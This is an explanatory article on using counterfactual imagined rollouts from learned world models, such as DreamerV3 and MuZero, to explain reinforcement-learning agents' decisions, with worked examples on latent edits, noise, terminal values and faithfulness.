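# Counterfactual imagined rollouts as explanations of model-based agent decisions

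## What are a world model, an imagined rollout and a counterfactual explanation?

A counterfactual imagined rollout is a way of explaining why a model-based agent chose one action rather than another. Such an agent has a learned model of its environment, which it can use to predict the results of its actions. To build the explanation, a researcher changes something inside the model, or substitutes an action the agent did not take, then runs the model forward without new input and turns the predicted situations into pictures. If a simulated car brakes behind a lorry, the pictures might show it keeping its speed on the same stretch of road without the lorry. A user would naturally conclude that the lorry made the car brake, but whether that conclusion is justified depends on how the researcher produced the pictures.

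### The parts of a world model

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms hold "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them before acting. The article also reports that AI researchers use the term for both video generators and robot controllers, and have no consensus on what a world model is or what it should predict. Research on explaining agents mostly uses a narrower sense from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. In this sense, a world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes under an agent's actions. According to the survey *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026), it only has to represent enough for useful prediction and control,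 so it can be an imperfect simulator.

DreamerV3 is a good example of an agent with a world model. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues trained it with a single configuration on more than 150 tasks, from simulated robots to the video game Minecraft (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, 2025). At each time step *t*, the agent receives an observation $x_t$ (usually an image) and takes an action $a_t$. Its world model keeps two sets of numbers. $h_t$ carries the history and $z_t$ describes the present moment. Together they form a vector called the latent state. Six components compute or read these numbers. In the table, a hat marks a prediction and the sign ~ means that the model draws a sample from a probability distribution.

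| Component | What it computes | Needs the observation $x_t$? |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence model | $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$ | No |
| Encoder | $z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$ | Yes |
| Dynamics predictor | $\hat{z}_t \sim p(\hat{z}_t \mid h_t)$ | No |
| Decoder | $\hat{x}_t \sim p(\hat{x}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | No |
| Reward predictor | $\hat{r}_t \sim p(\hat{r}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | No |
| Continue predictor | $\hat{c}_t \sim p(\hat{c}_t \mid h_t, z_t)$ | No |

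Only the encoder needs an observation. While the agent acts in its real environment, the encoder uses each new image to update $z_t$. Without images, the model can run by itself, using the dynamics predictor's guess $\hat{z}_t$ in place of $z_t$. The sequence model computes the next $h$ from the current latent state and an action, the dynamics predictor uses that $h$ to sample the next $\hat{z}$, and the cycle repeats. The resulting sequence of latent states is an imagined rollout. (Much of the literature treats the sequence model and the dynamics predictor as a single dynamics model, which predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.) The reward predictor can give an expected reward for every imagined step, and the continue predictor estimates whether the episode continues.

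The decoder turns a latent state into an image, but the next latent state does not depend on that image, so a rollout can run without decoding. Because of sampling, two rollouts from the same latent state under the same actions can diverge by chance. A difference between a factual rollout and a counterfactual one is therefore not necessarily the effect of what the researcher changed.

The guess can replace the encoder's output because training makes the two similar. One term of the training objective penalises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the dynamics predictor's distribution and the encoder's. Another term, with a tenth of the weight, pushes the encoder towards codes that are easier to predict. Both terms switch off once the divergence falls below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits), so some mismatch remains by design. A further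 term trains the decoder to reconstruct the image and the two other predictors to match the recorded rewards and episode endings. To show how far ahead the model can predict without further images, Hafner and colleagues gave it five images from an unseen video of a maze or a four-legged robot, plus the full list of actions, and had it predict the next 45 frames. They could compare those frames with the real video, but a counterfactual rollout usually has no such recording to check it against.

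A world model does not need a decoder. Zidan and colleagues give the example of MuZero, a game-playing system that predicts reward, value and policy without reconstructing observations. A researcher who wants pictures from such a system must add a post-hoc decoder, which is trained for inspection after the world model is frozen. In DreamerV3, the decoder also helps train the world model. When Hafner and colleagues blocked different learning signals in turn, they found that the agent's performance depended mostly on image reconstruction and less on predicting rewards and values. Training on reconstruction pushes the latent state to hold whatever helps redraw the image, whether or not it affects the choice of action. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, presents the successor system, Dreamer 4, which also learns its behaviour inside a world model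 and obtained diamonds in Minecraft after training only on recorded data.

### How the agent scores and chooses actions

A reward is the number an agent receives after a step, such as a point in a game or a penalty for a crash. The return adds up all rewards from the present onward and gives later ones less weight:

$$R_t = \sum_{\tau=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{\tau} r_{t+\tau}$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.997 in DreamerV3, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 74 percent as much as an immediate one. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps behaving as it does now. DreamerV3 estimates this value with a separate network, the critic.

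A policy is a function that maps a state directly to an action. In DreamerV3, the policy is a network called the actor, which assigns probabilities to the available actions and samples one. A planner chooses an action by comparing imagined rollouts at decision time. PlaNet, a predecessor of DreamerV3, is a planner, whereas DreamerV3 uses rollouts to train its actor and then acts without lookahead.

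Value also limits what a short sequence of pictures can explain. DreamerV3 trains on imagined rollouts of 16 steps and uses the critic's estimate for all later rewards. If an agent earned the same reward at every step, roughly 95 percent of its return would come after the sixteenth. A good part of what shaped the agent's preference can therefore be in the critic's estimate, a single number that the pictures don't show.

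### Two questions a user can ask

A counterfactual explanation explains an outcome by describing a change that would have made it different. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of a refused loan, where the applicant learns which entries on the form would have to change for the system to approve the loan. Unlike a loan system, an agent makes a sequence of decisions that change the situation it faces. A user can therefore vary the action or the situation to form a counterfactual.

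A counterfactual explanation can keep the situation fixed and change the agent's action. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) do this with COViz, a method they present in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*. At a given moment on a simulated highway, they force the car to take its second-best action, return control to its policy for a few more steps, and show the result next to what the car really did. Borrowing terms from the study of explanation, they call what happened the *fact* and the alternative the user had in mind the *foil*. COViz produces both by running and rewinding the simulator itself. Where nobody can rewind the environment, a world model can supply the foil, but the foil is then a prediction. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counts six works that compare an agent's sequence of actions with an altered one. Some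 researchers change actions for a different purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for alternative actions that would have led to a better outcome, which is closer to advice than to an account of the agent's reasons.

A counterfactual explanation can also change the state. For example, if a self-driving car takes the long way round, the explanation might be that it would have taken the short road if that road had not been blocked. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, produced such explanations for Atari games such as Space Invaders, using a generative network that alters the game image until the agent would choose another action. This is still the usual definition. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026)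 describes the aim as finding a similar state in which the agent would act differently, and adds that researchers have so far applied such methods only in simplified settings like grid worlds and Atari.

A user can construct a counterfactual explanation in two ways. They can choose an action and search for a state in which the agent would have taken it, as Olson and colleagues do, or they can choose a change and see what follows. In a world model, the second method starts with a latent edit, which is a deliberate change to the latent state. A rollout from the edited state is a counterfactual rollout, and so is a rollout from the original state with an action the agent did not take.

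It is easy to confuse what a different action would have led to with what would have made the agent choose it, because both describe something that did not happen. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) separate the two in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*. An ordinary world model, run forward, predicts what the user's preferred action would have led to, but they argue that this does not explain why the agent did something else. In their example, a robot fails to do what its user expects because of the colour of a pallet. A forward rollout of the expected action would show its consequences, but not that the colour mattered. They therefore train a second model that runs backwards in time and predicts what the situation should have been for the agent to prefer the user's action.

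Gajcin and Dusparic widen the second question further by adding goals, preferences between objectives, unexpected events and social expectations to the visible features of a state as things that could have been different. For example, a taxi may take a detour because it is on its way to collect another passenger. An image of the street can show the detour but has no obvious way to show the goal behind it. They also criticise existing methods for judging similarity by features alone. Two game screens can look nearly identical yet be many moves apart, so a change that looks small can be one the agent could not easily have encountered.

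### Faithful, plausible and accurate

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes the plausibility of an explanation from its faithfulness, and most later work uses this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how closely it reflects the reasoning that produced the decision. The paper is about language-processing systems, but the definitions also apply to imagined rollouts. A decoded image is plausible if it looks like a possible scene, whether or not it reflects what the agent used. A rollout is a faithful explanation if it shows what determined the agent's decision. A rollout also predicts the environment, so it has a third property, accuracy, which is how well it matches what the environment would really do.

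Each property can occur without the other two. Suppose a driver leaves the main road and her passenger asks why.

- *Plausible only.* She says that they would have sat in a traffic jam at the bridge. The passenger believes her. In truth the bridge is clear, and she turned off out of habit.
- *Accurate only.* She again turned off out of habit, but jokes that a herd of cows would have blocked their way. The passenger does not believe a word of it. There happen to be cows on the bridge.
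- *Faithful only.* She says that a black cat had just crossed the main road and they would have crashed. The passenger finds this absurd and the road is perfectly safe, but the cat really is why she turned.

If an agent bases a decision on a false prediction, a faithful explanation has to show that prediction as the agent made it. Correcting it would make the explanation less faithful.

Similarly, *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* warns that a video generator may produce strikingly realistic futures and still be unreliable for control, while a model that has captured the state relevant to a decision may render it poorly. Good or poor image quality is therefore only weak evidence of how useful a model is for decisions. The most worrying error for a user is a convincing picture that has no connection to the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's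 prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's reasoning. They suggest that plausible but unfaithful may be the worst combination in that case. They also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, since every explanation simplifies, and they call for judging faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. That degree can't be measured directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers must rely on proxies, which rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness.

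In the example of the car and the lorry, an edit, a rollout and a decoder produce the empty road that the user sees, and each step can break the link between that picture and the agent's decision. The edit may remove the lorry but also make an unnoticed change to the car's recorded speed. The rollout may reach situations that were absent from the dynamics model's training data. The decoder may draw a clear road from a latent state that still contains the values that make the policy brake. In each case, the user could see the same pictures and draw the same conclusion about the lorry. The central question is whether such pictures show what the agent relied on or only a plausible scene.

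## How is a counterfactual imagined rollout made?

To make a counterfactual rollout, a researcher picks the decision to explain and infers the latent state the agent had at that moment. They edit this state, run the dynamics model forward under specified actions, and decode each predicted state into an image. They then compare the result with a rollout from the unedited state. Almost every step involves a choice that can change the images, and a user who sees only the images cannot tell which choices the researcher made.

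### A worked example

A cart stands at a fork. It can go through a door, which takes three steps, or take a detour, which takes six. Each step costs 1 point, and reaching the goal earns 10. The detour always reaches the goal, but the door route reaches it only if the door is open. Nothing is random, and later rewards count in full. The cart has a planner that imagines both routes, adds up the rewards and picks the route with the higher return. One number in its latent state, "door open", is 0 for a closed door and 1 for an open one.

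The cart takes the detour, and a user asks why. The door was closed, so the encoder had set the number representing the door in the latent state to 0. The researcher changes that number to 1, keeps the rest of the latent state the same and runs the planner again to compare the routes.

| Latent state | Return through the door | Return by the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Door open" = 0 (what happened) | 3 × (−1) = −3 | 6 × (−1) + 10 = 4 | Detour |
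| "Door open" = 1 (after the edit) | 3 × (−1) + 10 = 7 | 6 × (−1) + 10 = 4 | Through the door |

The edit raises the door route's return by 10 and leaves the detour's unchanged, so the planner now chooses the door route. If the researcher decodes the chosen route in each case, the user sees the cart go around a closed door and then pass through an open one. The user concludes that the closed door caused the detour, which is correct here because the planner chose by comparing exactly these returns and the edit changed only the door.

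The size of an edit can matter as well as its content. Suppose the number were the probability *p* that the door is open. The expected return through the door would be 10*p* − 3, which exceeds the detour's 4 only if *p* is above 0.7. If the edit changed *p* from 0 to 0.6, the cart would still take the detour, and the user might wrongly conclude that the door was irrelevant.

### From the decision to the pictures

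The timing of an edit can determine whether it has any effect. Suppose the researcher opens the imaginary door when the cart is already two steps into the detour. Finishing the detour takes four more steps, for a return of 6, while going back to the fork and through the door takes five, for a return of 5. The cart therefore continues the detour, even though it only took that route because the door was closed.

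Once the researcher has chosen a moment, the encoder reads some of the recorded history up to that point, and the amount varies. In *RolloutFaith*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure to test whether edits can repair a world model's faulty predictions. They gave 64 frames to DreamerV3, eight to STORM, which uses a transformer, and four to DIAMOND, which generates images by diffusion. If a lorry left the camera's view before the first of these frames, the latent state cannot represent it. DreamerV3's encoder also samples $z_t$, so two passes over the same history can produce different latent states. The safest option is to save the latent state the agent had when it acted.

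The researcher can then make the edit once or repeat it at every step. In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) edit once and let the model continue by itself for 12 steps. In the cart example, a single edit would show what happens if the door is open now. If the model has learned that doors swing shut, the door may close again before the cart arrives. Repeating the edit would instead show what happens if someone holds the door open.

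Someone or something also has to supply the actions after the edit. *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) lists four sources for them: random sequences, proposals from the policy, candidates from a planner, and a store of past experience. In the example of the cart, the source determines what the user learns:

- *A fixed sequence.* If the cart takes the detour in both rollouts, the return is 4 each time and the pictures differ only in the door. If it takes the door route in both, the returns are −3 and 7. This shows why the route was a bad idea with the door closed, but not what the cart would have chosen with it open.
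- *The policy.* If the agent has a policy, it can pick each action from the latest imagined state. The rollout then shows how the agent would behave after the edit. A policy that samples its actions adds another source of chance.
- *A fresh plan.* The planner compares the routes again after the edit and the cart goes through the door. The user sees the choice change, but the later pictures now combine the effect of the open door with that of the new actions.

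Both rollouts must use the same actions to isolate the effect of the edit on the predictions, as in the experiments of Yao and colleagues. But explaining the agent's choice requires letting the agent choose differently.

The researcher must also choose how long a rollout runs. The cart's detour earns its reward only at step six. If the researcher stopped the rollouts after three steps and added no estimate of later rewards, both routes would have a return of −3 with the door closed, and the rollouts would show no reason to prefer the detour.

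Decoding leaves DreamerV3's predictions unchanged, but in DIAMOND each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next one. With either model, the counterfactual rollout should be compared with an imagined rollout from the unedited state, not with the recorded video. A world model makes mistakes even without an edit, and a comparison with the recording would make those mistakes look like effects of the edit. Yao and colleagues also score the edited frame separately from the eight that follow, since an edit's effect can show in that frame and then fade.

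### Four ways to edit the latent state

The cart's latent state has a number labelled "door open", but real latent states have no such labels. The model that Liu and Chen study, for example, summarises two colliding discs in 192 numbers, and training does not give any of those numbers a fixed physical meaning. A researcher therefore needs a way to translate "open the door" into a change to many numbers at once.

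The researcher can change what the agent saw and **encode the altered observation**. Liu and Chen do this to obtain a reference for their other edits. Their model receives the discs' positions and velocities as numbers. They change one component of one disc's velocity, pass the altered observation through the model's normal update and have the model predict what follows. Everything else about the discs stays the same at the moment of the edit. Later positions and collisions may change, and the rollout should show those consequences.

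With images, the researcher could paint out the lorry without knowing where the latent state stores lorries. In DreamerV3, however, altering the current image changes $z_t$ but not $h_t$, which still records the lorry from the earlier frames. The model then continues from a state in which a lorry has vanished, and could reasonably predict that it will reappear. To remove the lorry properly, the researcher has to repaint the earlier frames too. Some changes are also hard to paint, such as a change to a car's speed, which a single image does not show.

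**Move along a direction found by a probe.** A probe is a simple model that learns to read a property, such as whether a door is open, from the latent state. If the probe is linear, its reading is $w \cdot z + b$, where $z$ stands for the whole latent state and $w$ holds one weight for each of its numbers. The smallest edit that raises the reading by an amount $\Delta$ is

$$\delta = \frac{\Delta}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

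For example, if the latent state has two numbers and $w = (3, 4)$, an edit of (0.6, 0.8) raises the reading by 5, since 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. Alternatively, a researcher can average the latent states with a high value of the property, subtract the average of those with a low value, and use the result as the direction. Yao and colleagues test versions of both methods. They also limit the length of each edit to the 90th percentile of correction lengths in their training data, so that no method gains an advantage by making larger edits.

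Liu and Chen learn their directions from pairs. They compute the difference between the edited and unedited latent states for many training examples, find a few directions that capture most of it, and fit a map from the requested change to an amount along each direction. In their main experiments, four directions are enough. The new latent state is

$$z^* = z + U c,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the directions and $c$ holds the four amounts. At test time, the map needs only the current state of the discs and the requested change.

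A direction can be misleading in two ways. First, if the training data contained lorries mainly in slow traffic, a "lorry" direction may also encode low speed, so removing the lorry would also speed up the car. Second, as Liu and Chen point out, a probe may be able to read a quantity that the dynamics do not use. Editing that quantity would change the probe's reading but not the predicted future or the agent's choice.

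A researcher can **swap in part of another state** by copying values from a latent state that already has the wanted property into the state they want to change. Yao and colleagues call their version Reference Activation Patching. When a model's prediction has drifted from reality, they replace some of its internal values with the ones it computes from the real observation at that moment. To explain the cart's detour, a researcher could instead copy values from a recording in which the door was open.

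A swap needs no probe and uses values that the model actually produced, but it may change more than the door. If the cart in the other recording was moving faster, its speed could be copied too. Swapping every value would turn the counterfactual rollout into a rollout of the other episode. Swapping fewer values reduces the risk of copying too much but makes it more likely that some of the information about the door is missed. In DreamerV3 and STORM, Yao and colleagues replace only the values that set the probabilities for the current $z$, and keep the model's memory of earlier steps.

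**Search by gradient.** A gradient search starts from the desired outcome and looks for a change that produces it, whereas in the other three methods the researcher chooses a change and then observes the outcome. Gajcin and Dusparic say counterfactual explanations are usually found by minimising a loss that combines the desired result with similarity to the original. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) does something similar in a latent space. In its motivating example, the user of a self-driving car wants to know what would make the car treat a street as riskier, and would be reassured if the answer were adding jaywalkers.

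They trained a variational autoencoder, which compresses an observation into a latent vector and reconstructs it, on 1,000 recorded episodes from each of three games. From the same vector, the network also learned to predict three outcomes: the value the agent assigns to the situation, how certain it is of its action, and how much its best and worst options differ. To raise or lower an outcome $y$, they repeat two small steps:

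$$z \leftarrow z + s\,\lambda_1 \nabla_z y, \qquad z \leftarrow z + \lambda_2 \nabla_z\, p(\mathrm{dec}(z)).$$

The first step moves the vector in the direction that changes the predicted outcome fastest, with $s$ set to 1 or −1. The second step makes the decoded scene more likely. The true probability *p* of a scene is unknown, so Yeh and colleagues decode the vector, encode and decode the result again, and reduce the difference between the two decoded versions. The search ends when the predicted outcome has changed by the required amount, or after 1,000 rounds.

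In a scenario from the strategy game StarCraft II, the search reached the required outcome for 97 percent of queries. Its scenes differed from the original by 83 changed features, compared with 1,746 for the most similar recorded scene with the required outcome. The generated scenes were less plausible, with an average anomaly score of 34, compared with 8 for the recorded ones. A step meant to correct this only reduced the number of anomalous scenes from 48 to 46. Training the latent space on outcomes as well as images made a larger difference. With images alone, the search produced 107 anomalous scenes and succeeded for only 81 percent of queries.

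The success rates need some caution because they depend on the same predictor that guides the search. A scene that changes the prediction may not have the same effect on the agent. The method also searches a latent space that is not the agent's own, and Yeh and colleagues decode a single scene without any rollout. To use their method for a counterfactual rollout, a researcher would have to search the world model's latent space using gradients from the agent's own critic or policy, then run the model forward from the result. Such an edit would change the agent's real outcome by construction, but the decoded picture might still not show what changed.

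Each of these methods can fail to produce the situation the researcher intended, so the edit itself needs testing.

### Holding chance fixed

Suppose that an outcome is the sum of an action and some random noise. An agent takes action 1 and the outcome is 3. A strict counterfactual works out what action 0 would have led to on the same occasion:

1. Infer the hidden noise. Since 3 = 1 + 2, the noise was 2.
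2. Change one thing. Replace action 1 with action 0 and leave the rest alone.
3. Predict under the same noise. The outcome would have been 0 + 2 = 2.

The action therefore made a difference of 1. If the researcher draws new noise instead and gets −1, the predicted outcome for action 0 is −1. The difference from the real outcome is now 4, but 3 of those 4 points come from the change in noise.

Causality researchers usually call these steps abduction, action and prediction. An ordinary imagined rollout skips abduction. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) notes, for example, that Dreamer rolls out one trajectory from a single sampled state. Random draws are useful for training a policy, because the policy should cope with many possible futures and not just the one that occurred. However, such a rollout does not depend on how chance turned out in the real episode. Work with "counterfactual"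 in its title may use the word only for alternative actions. For example, the rollouts in *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* are of this ordinary kind.

If both rollouts are imaginary, using the same random numbers for both solves the problem. In the example above, a shared draw of −1 gives an outcome of 0 for action 1 and −1 for action 0. The difference is correctly 1, although neither outcome matches the real one. Yao and colleagues share noise in this way and repeat every comparison with three different seeds. Their method isolates the effect of an edit inside the model, but does not recreate what happened in the real episode.

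Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Back*, build models that do. They treat the environment as a fixed function that turns a state $x_i$, an action $a_i$ and noise $u_i$ into the next state. An ordinary world model predicts the next state from $x_i$ and $a_i$. Their counterfactual world model also receives a recorded transition $o_i$, which consists of a state, the action taken there and the state that followed:

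$$p(x_{i+1} \mid x_i, a_i, o_i) = \int p(u_i \mid o_i)\, \mathbf{1}\big(x_{i+1} = f(x_i, a_i, u_i)\big)\, du_i$$

The model takes every value of the noise that could have produced the recorded transition, weights each by its probability, and applies the new action under each one. Kim and colleagues compare the difference between the two kinds of model to the difference between generating a picture and editing one.

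They build such models in two ways. If they can run the environment twice under the same noise, they train directly on pairs of outcomes. In one of their experiments, which has the same structure as the sum above, an agent has to pick an action that matches a number it sees. An ordinary model has to learn how the noise varies, while the counterfactual model only has to subtract the old action from the recorded outcome and add the new one. With a noise standard deviation of 60, the ordinary model's estimates of how to improve the policy varied about 44 times as much as the counterfactual model's.

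Most environments don't allow a second run under the same noise. For these, Kim and colleagues start with an ordinary diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image in several small steps. They run a deterministic version of this process backwards to recover the noise from which the model would have generated a recorded frame, given the recorded frames and action that came before it. They then run the model forwards from this noise with a different action.

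They tested this on the dinosaur game in the Chrome browser, where the player has to jump, duck or stand as cacti and birds appear at random. When a new obstacle came into view, the counterfactual model's image of that region differed from the recording by an average of 2.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. The ordinary model, which had to predict the obstacle, was off by 9.6. This comparison favours the counterfactual model because it receives the recorded frame as input, and copying that frame would give a perfect score. But its images also reflected the new action, and a separate network that identifies actions from images scored 0.999 out of 1 on them.

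Kim and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this method can give exact counterfactuals even if the model is wrong about how often random events occur. For example, a model that underestimates the number of birds can still reproduce the bird in the recording.

Recovering the noise does not always determine what would have happened. Suppose the noise in the earlier sum is equally likely to be positive or negative, and adds to the outcome under action 1 but subtracts from it under action 0. Each action would produce the same range of outcomes as before, so no amount of data from single runs could reveal the difference. Yet the answer for action 0 would now be −2 instead of 2. In other cases, the recording does not contain the noise at all, as in Kim and colleagues' example of a gamble that nobody played. The counterfactual is then a range of possible outcomes, and a single sequence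 of pictures would make it look more certain than it is.

Neither problem matters much for training policies, which is their purpose, because they prove that any mechanism consistent with the data gives correct policy updates on average. That guarantee doesn't extend to explanations, because the user sees one particular alternative future and takes it for what would have happened.

Even a perfect counterfactual of this kind may not explain the agent's choice. Suppose the cart's door is open with probability 0.8 and the cart cannot see it from the fork. Going through the door has an expected return of 5, compared with 4 for the detour, so the cart heads for the door. The door turns out to be closed, and the return is −3. A strict counterfactual correctly shows that the detour would have been better by 7 points this time, but that information was not available when the cart chose. To show the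 basis for the choice, the researcher has to imagine many futures from the fork, with the door open in about four out of five.

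## Does the agent consult imagined rollouts when it decides?

The cart at the fork imagined both routes, compared their returns and took the better one, so pictures of those routes show the basis for its choice. Many agents with a world model don't make this kind of comparison when they act. Some use imagined rollouts only in training, and some generate a picture of the future that may have no influence on the action. A researcher can run any of these world models forward from the moment of the decision and get pictures that look just like the cart's, so a user can't tell what the pictures are evidence of without knowing what the agent computed at that moment.

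### What different agents compute

*On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hamrick, Friesen et al., 2020) distinguishes decision-time planning, which uses the model to select an action, from background planning, which uses the model to update a policy. DreamerV3 plans only in the background. It trains its actor on imagined rollouts, but it selects each action with a single pass through the actor, without generating any rollouts.

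A rollout that a researcher displays for such an agent is therefore a new simulation. It can also serve as a sample of the rollouts the policy was trained on, if the actor picks the actions and the rollout is no longer than the 16 steps used in training. The match is still loose because the world model and the actor both kept changing during training, so many of the rollouts that shaped the final policy came from earlier versions of the two. A rollout of the action the user expected is even less representative, since the actor may hardly ever have tried that action in imagination.

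Model-predictive planners, such as TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel, imagine many candidate action sequences from the current latent state, score each rollout, act on the best ones and then plan again. If the researcher saved the candidates and their scores, a displayed rollout is a record of the decision. This can also be true of a rollout of the foil, the alternative action the user asks about. Suppose a user asks why a robot didn't turn left. If the candidates included a left turn, the researcher can show the rollout the planner rejected and its score. If they didn't, a rollout of the left turn is a new simulation, and the correct answer is that the planner never evaluated a left turn.

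MuZero searches a tree whose root is the current latent state. Each simulation starts at the root and chooses actions by a rule that favours high estimated returns, few previous tries and high probability under a policy network. When the simulation reaches an untried action, the model predicts a reward and a new latent state, and a network estimates the value of that state. MuZero uses the reward and value to update the estimated return of every action along the path. After a fixed number of simulations (50 in most of the environments that Hamrick and colleagues used), the agent samples its action, favouring those the search visited most.

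The record of a MuZero decision is the whole tree, and any single path is a selection from it. MuZero's dynamics model is deterministic, so a researcher who saved the root state and the actions can reproduce a path exactly. But the agent may not follow even its most visited path, because it searches again at the next step. (Showing any path as pictures also requires a post-hoc decoder.)

Robots add a further group. A world action model predicts both future camera images and the robot's actions. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-WAM*, describe three designs:

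- *Video first.* The model generates a future video and then predicts actions from it. The video is a record of something the action stage received, although that stage also receives the current image and could ignore the video.
- *Joint.* The model starts from noise and refines the video and the actions together, while each can draw on the other. The video is a record of something the model computed alongside the action. The action stream had access only to unfinished versions of it, and may have made little use of them.
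- *No imagination.* The model learns to predict video during training but produces only actions when the robot is running. If a researcher has it generate a video afterwards, the video is a new simulation.

| Agent | What it computes when it acts | What a displayed rollout is |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | One pass through the policy | A new simulation, at best similar to the training rollouts |
| TD-MPC2, LeWorldModel | Scores for many candidate rollouts | A record, if the planner scored that candidate |
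| MuZero | A tree of latent states with estimated returns | One path out of the record |
| World action model, video first | A video, then actions | A record of an input to the action stage |
| World action model, joint | A video and actions together | A record, with unknown influence on the action |
| World action model, no imagination | Actions only | A new simulation |

The table describes rollouts from the state the agent was actually in. A rollout from an edited latent state is always a new simulation, because the agent never made a decision there. When a researcher edits a planner's latent state and reruns the planner, the new rollouts and scores come from the same procedure that produced the original decision. DreamerV3, by contrast, chooses an action with one pass through the actor. If removing the lorry from its latent state changes the action from braking to accelerating, that is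 evidence about the policy. The world model generates the images of the car driving along the empty road afterwards, so the actor does not use them to choose the action.

### The value after the last picture

Even a complete record of a planner's rollouts can leave out what settled the choice. A planner usually imagines only a few steps and then adds an estimate of everything that follows. A common score for a rollout of $H$ steps is

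$$S = \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k\, \hat r_k + \gamma^H\, \hat v(\hat s_H),$$

where $\hat r_k$ is the predicted reward at step $k$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\hat v(\hat s_H)$ is the terminal value, which is the estimated return from the last imagined state onwards. MuZero combines predicted rewards and an estimated value in the same way along each path of its tree.

Suppose a cart can turn left into a corridor with a coin at every step, or right into an empty corridor. Each coin is worth 1 point, the planner imagines three steps, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The terminal value is then multiplied by 0.9³ = 0.729.

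| Route | Predicted rewards | Discounted sum | Terminal value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1, 1, 1 | 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71 | 2 | 2.71 + 0.729 × 2 = 4.17 |
| Right | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 + 0.729 × 6 = 4.37 |

The cart turns right, passing up three coins for an empty corridor, and a user who watches the two rollouts cannot tell why from the pictures. If the terminal value on the right were 5 instead of 6, the score there would drop to 3.65 and the cart would turn left, but the pictures and predicted rewards would be the same. The decision switches at a terminal value of about 5.7, and the user cannot see whether the estimate is above or below that.

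The simplest remedy is to print the terminal value next to the pictures. The researcher could also extend the right-hand rollout until something valuable appears, but the planner never imagined those extra steps. If the extra steps show a pile of coins around the corner, the user will assume that the cart was heading for the coins, but the planner had only the number 6.

The terminal value may also be wrong for the actions users ask about. Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn without guidance from the policy network. Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, has five possible actions, so with five steps of this search the agent tried each action once and took the one with the highest estimated value. It did substantially worse than an agent that followed the policy network alone. The same drop occurred when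 the search used the real simulator instead of the learned model, so errors in the predicted states can't have been the cause. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that the value estimates are less reliable for actions the policy seldom takes. A user's foil is often such an action, so its rollout could be accurate and still end with a terminal value that is badly off.

### How much MuZero's search contributes

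MuZero is an older system, but its design let Hamrick and colleagues test separately what planning contributes during training and when the agent acts. They used eight tasks, including two Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a small board and simulated robots. They scaled the results so that a random policy scores 0 percent and the full system 100 percent, then took medians across tasks.

A version that looked only one step ahead to compute its learning targets, and never used tree search to act, reached 46.7 percent. Using deeper search to compute the targets raised this to 68.5 percent. Using search only to choose actions during training, so that the agent learned from better games, gave a similar 66.7 percent. With both, the agent reached 90.3 percent without any search during the final test. Search at test time supplied the rest. In a separate comparison that left out Go, it added 7.4 percentage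 points. Only Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, benefited strongly from it.

So the policy network can learn most of what the search contributes, which complicates the claim that a MuZero rollout is a record of the decision. The agent chooses its action from the search results, but the policy network guides the search and might have picked the same action without it. In that case, the search that produced the displayed rollout did not change the action. A researcher can check this for a single decision by comparing the action the policy network ranked first with the action the search visited most. If they differ, the search changed the choice, and the researcher can look for the reason in its rollouts and values.

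The median scores don't measure how often search changes the agent's action. Two agents can score equally well with different actions, and a search that rarely changes the action could still prevent the worst mistakes. Hamrick and colleagues also note that most of their environments were deterministic and fully observable, and suggest that many popular test environments may not require sophisticated planning.

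More search did not reliably help, either. When they raised the number of simulations at test time to 625, the median reward fell 4.7 points below the baseline, possibly because errors in the learned model accumulate. During training, trees only two steps deep were enough to produce reasonable policies, even for Sokoban and Go. For an agent like this, a short rollout with its terminal value may explain a decision more fully than a long, detailed rollout.

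### Rollouts can predict an agent that never used them

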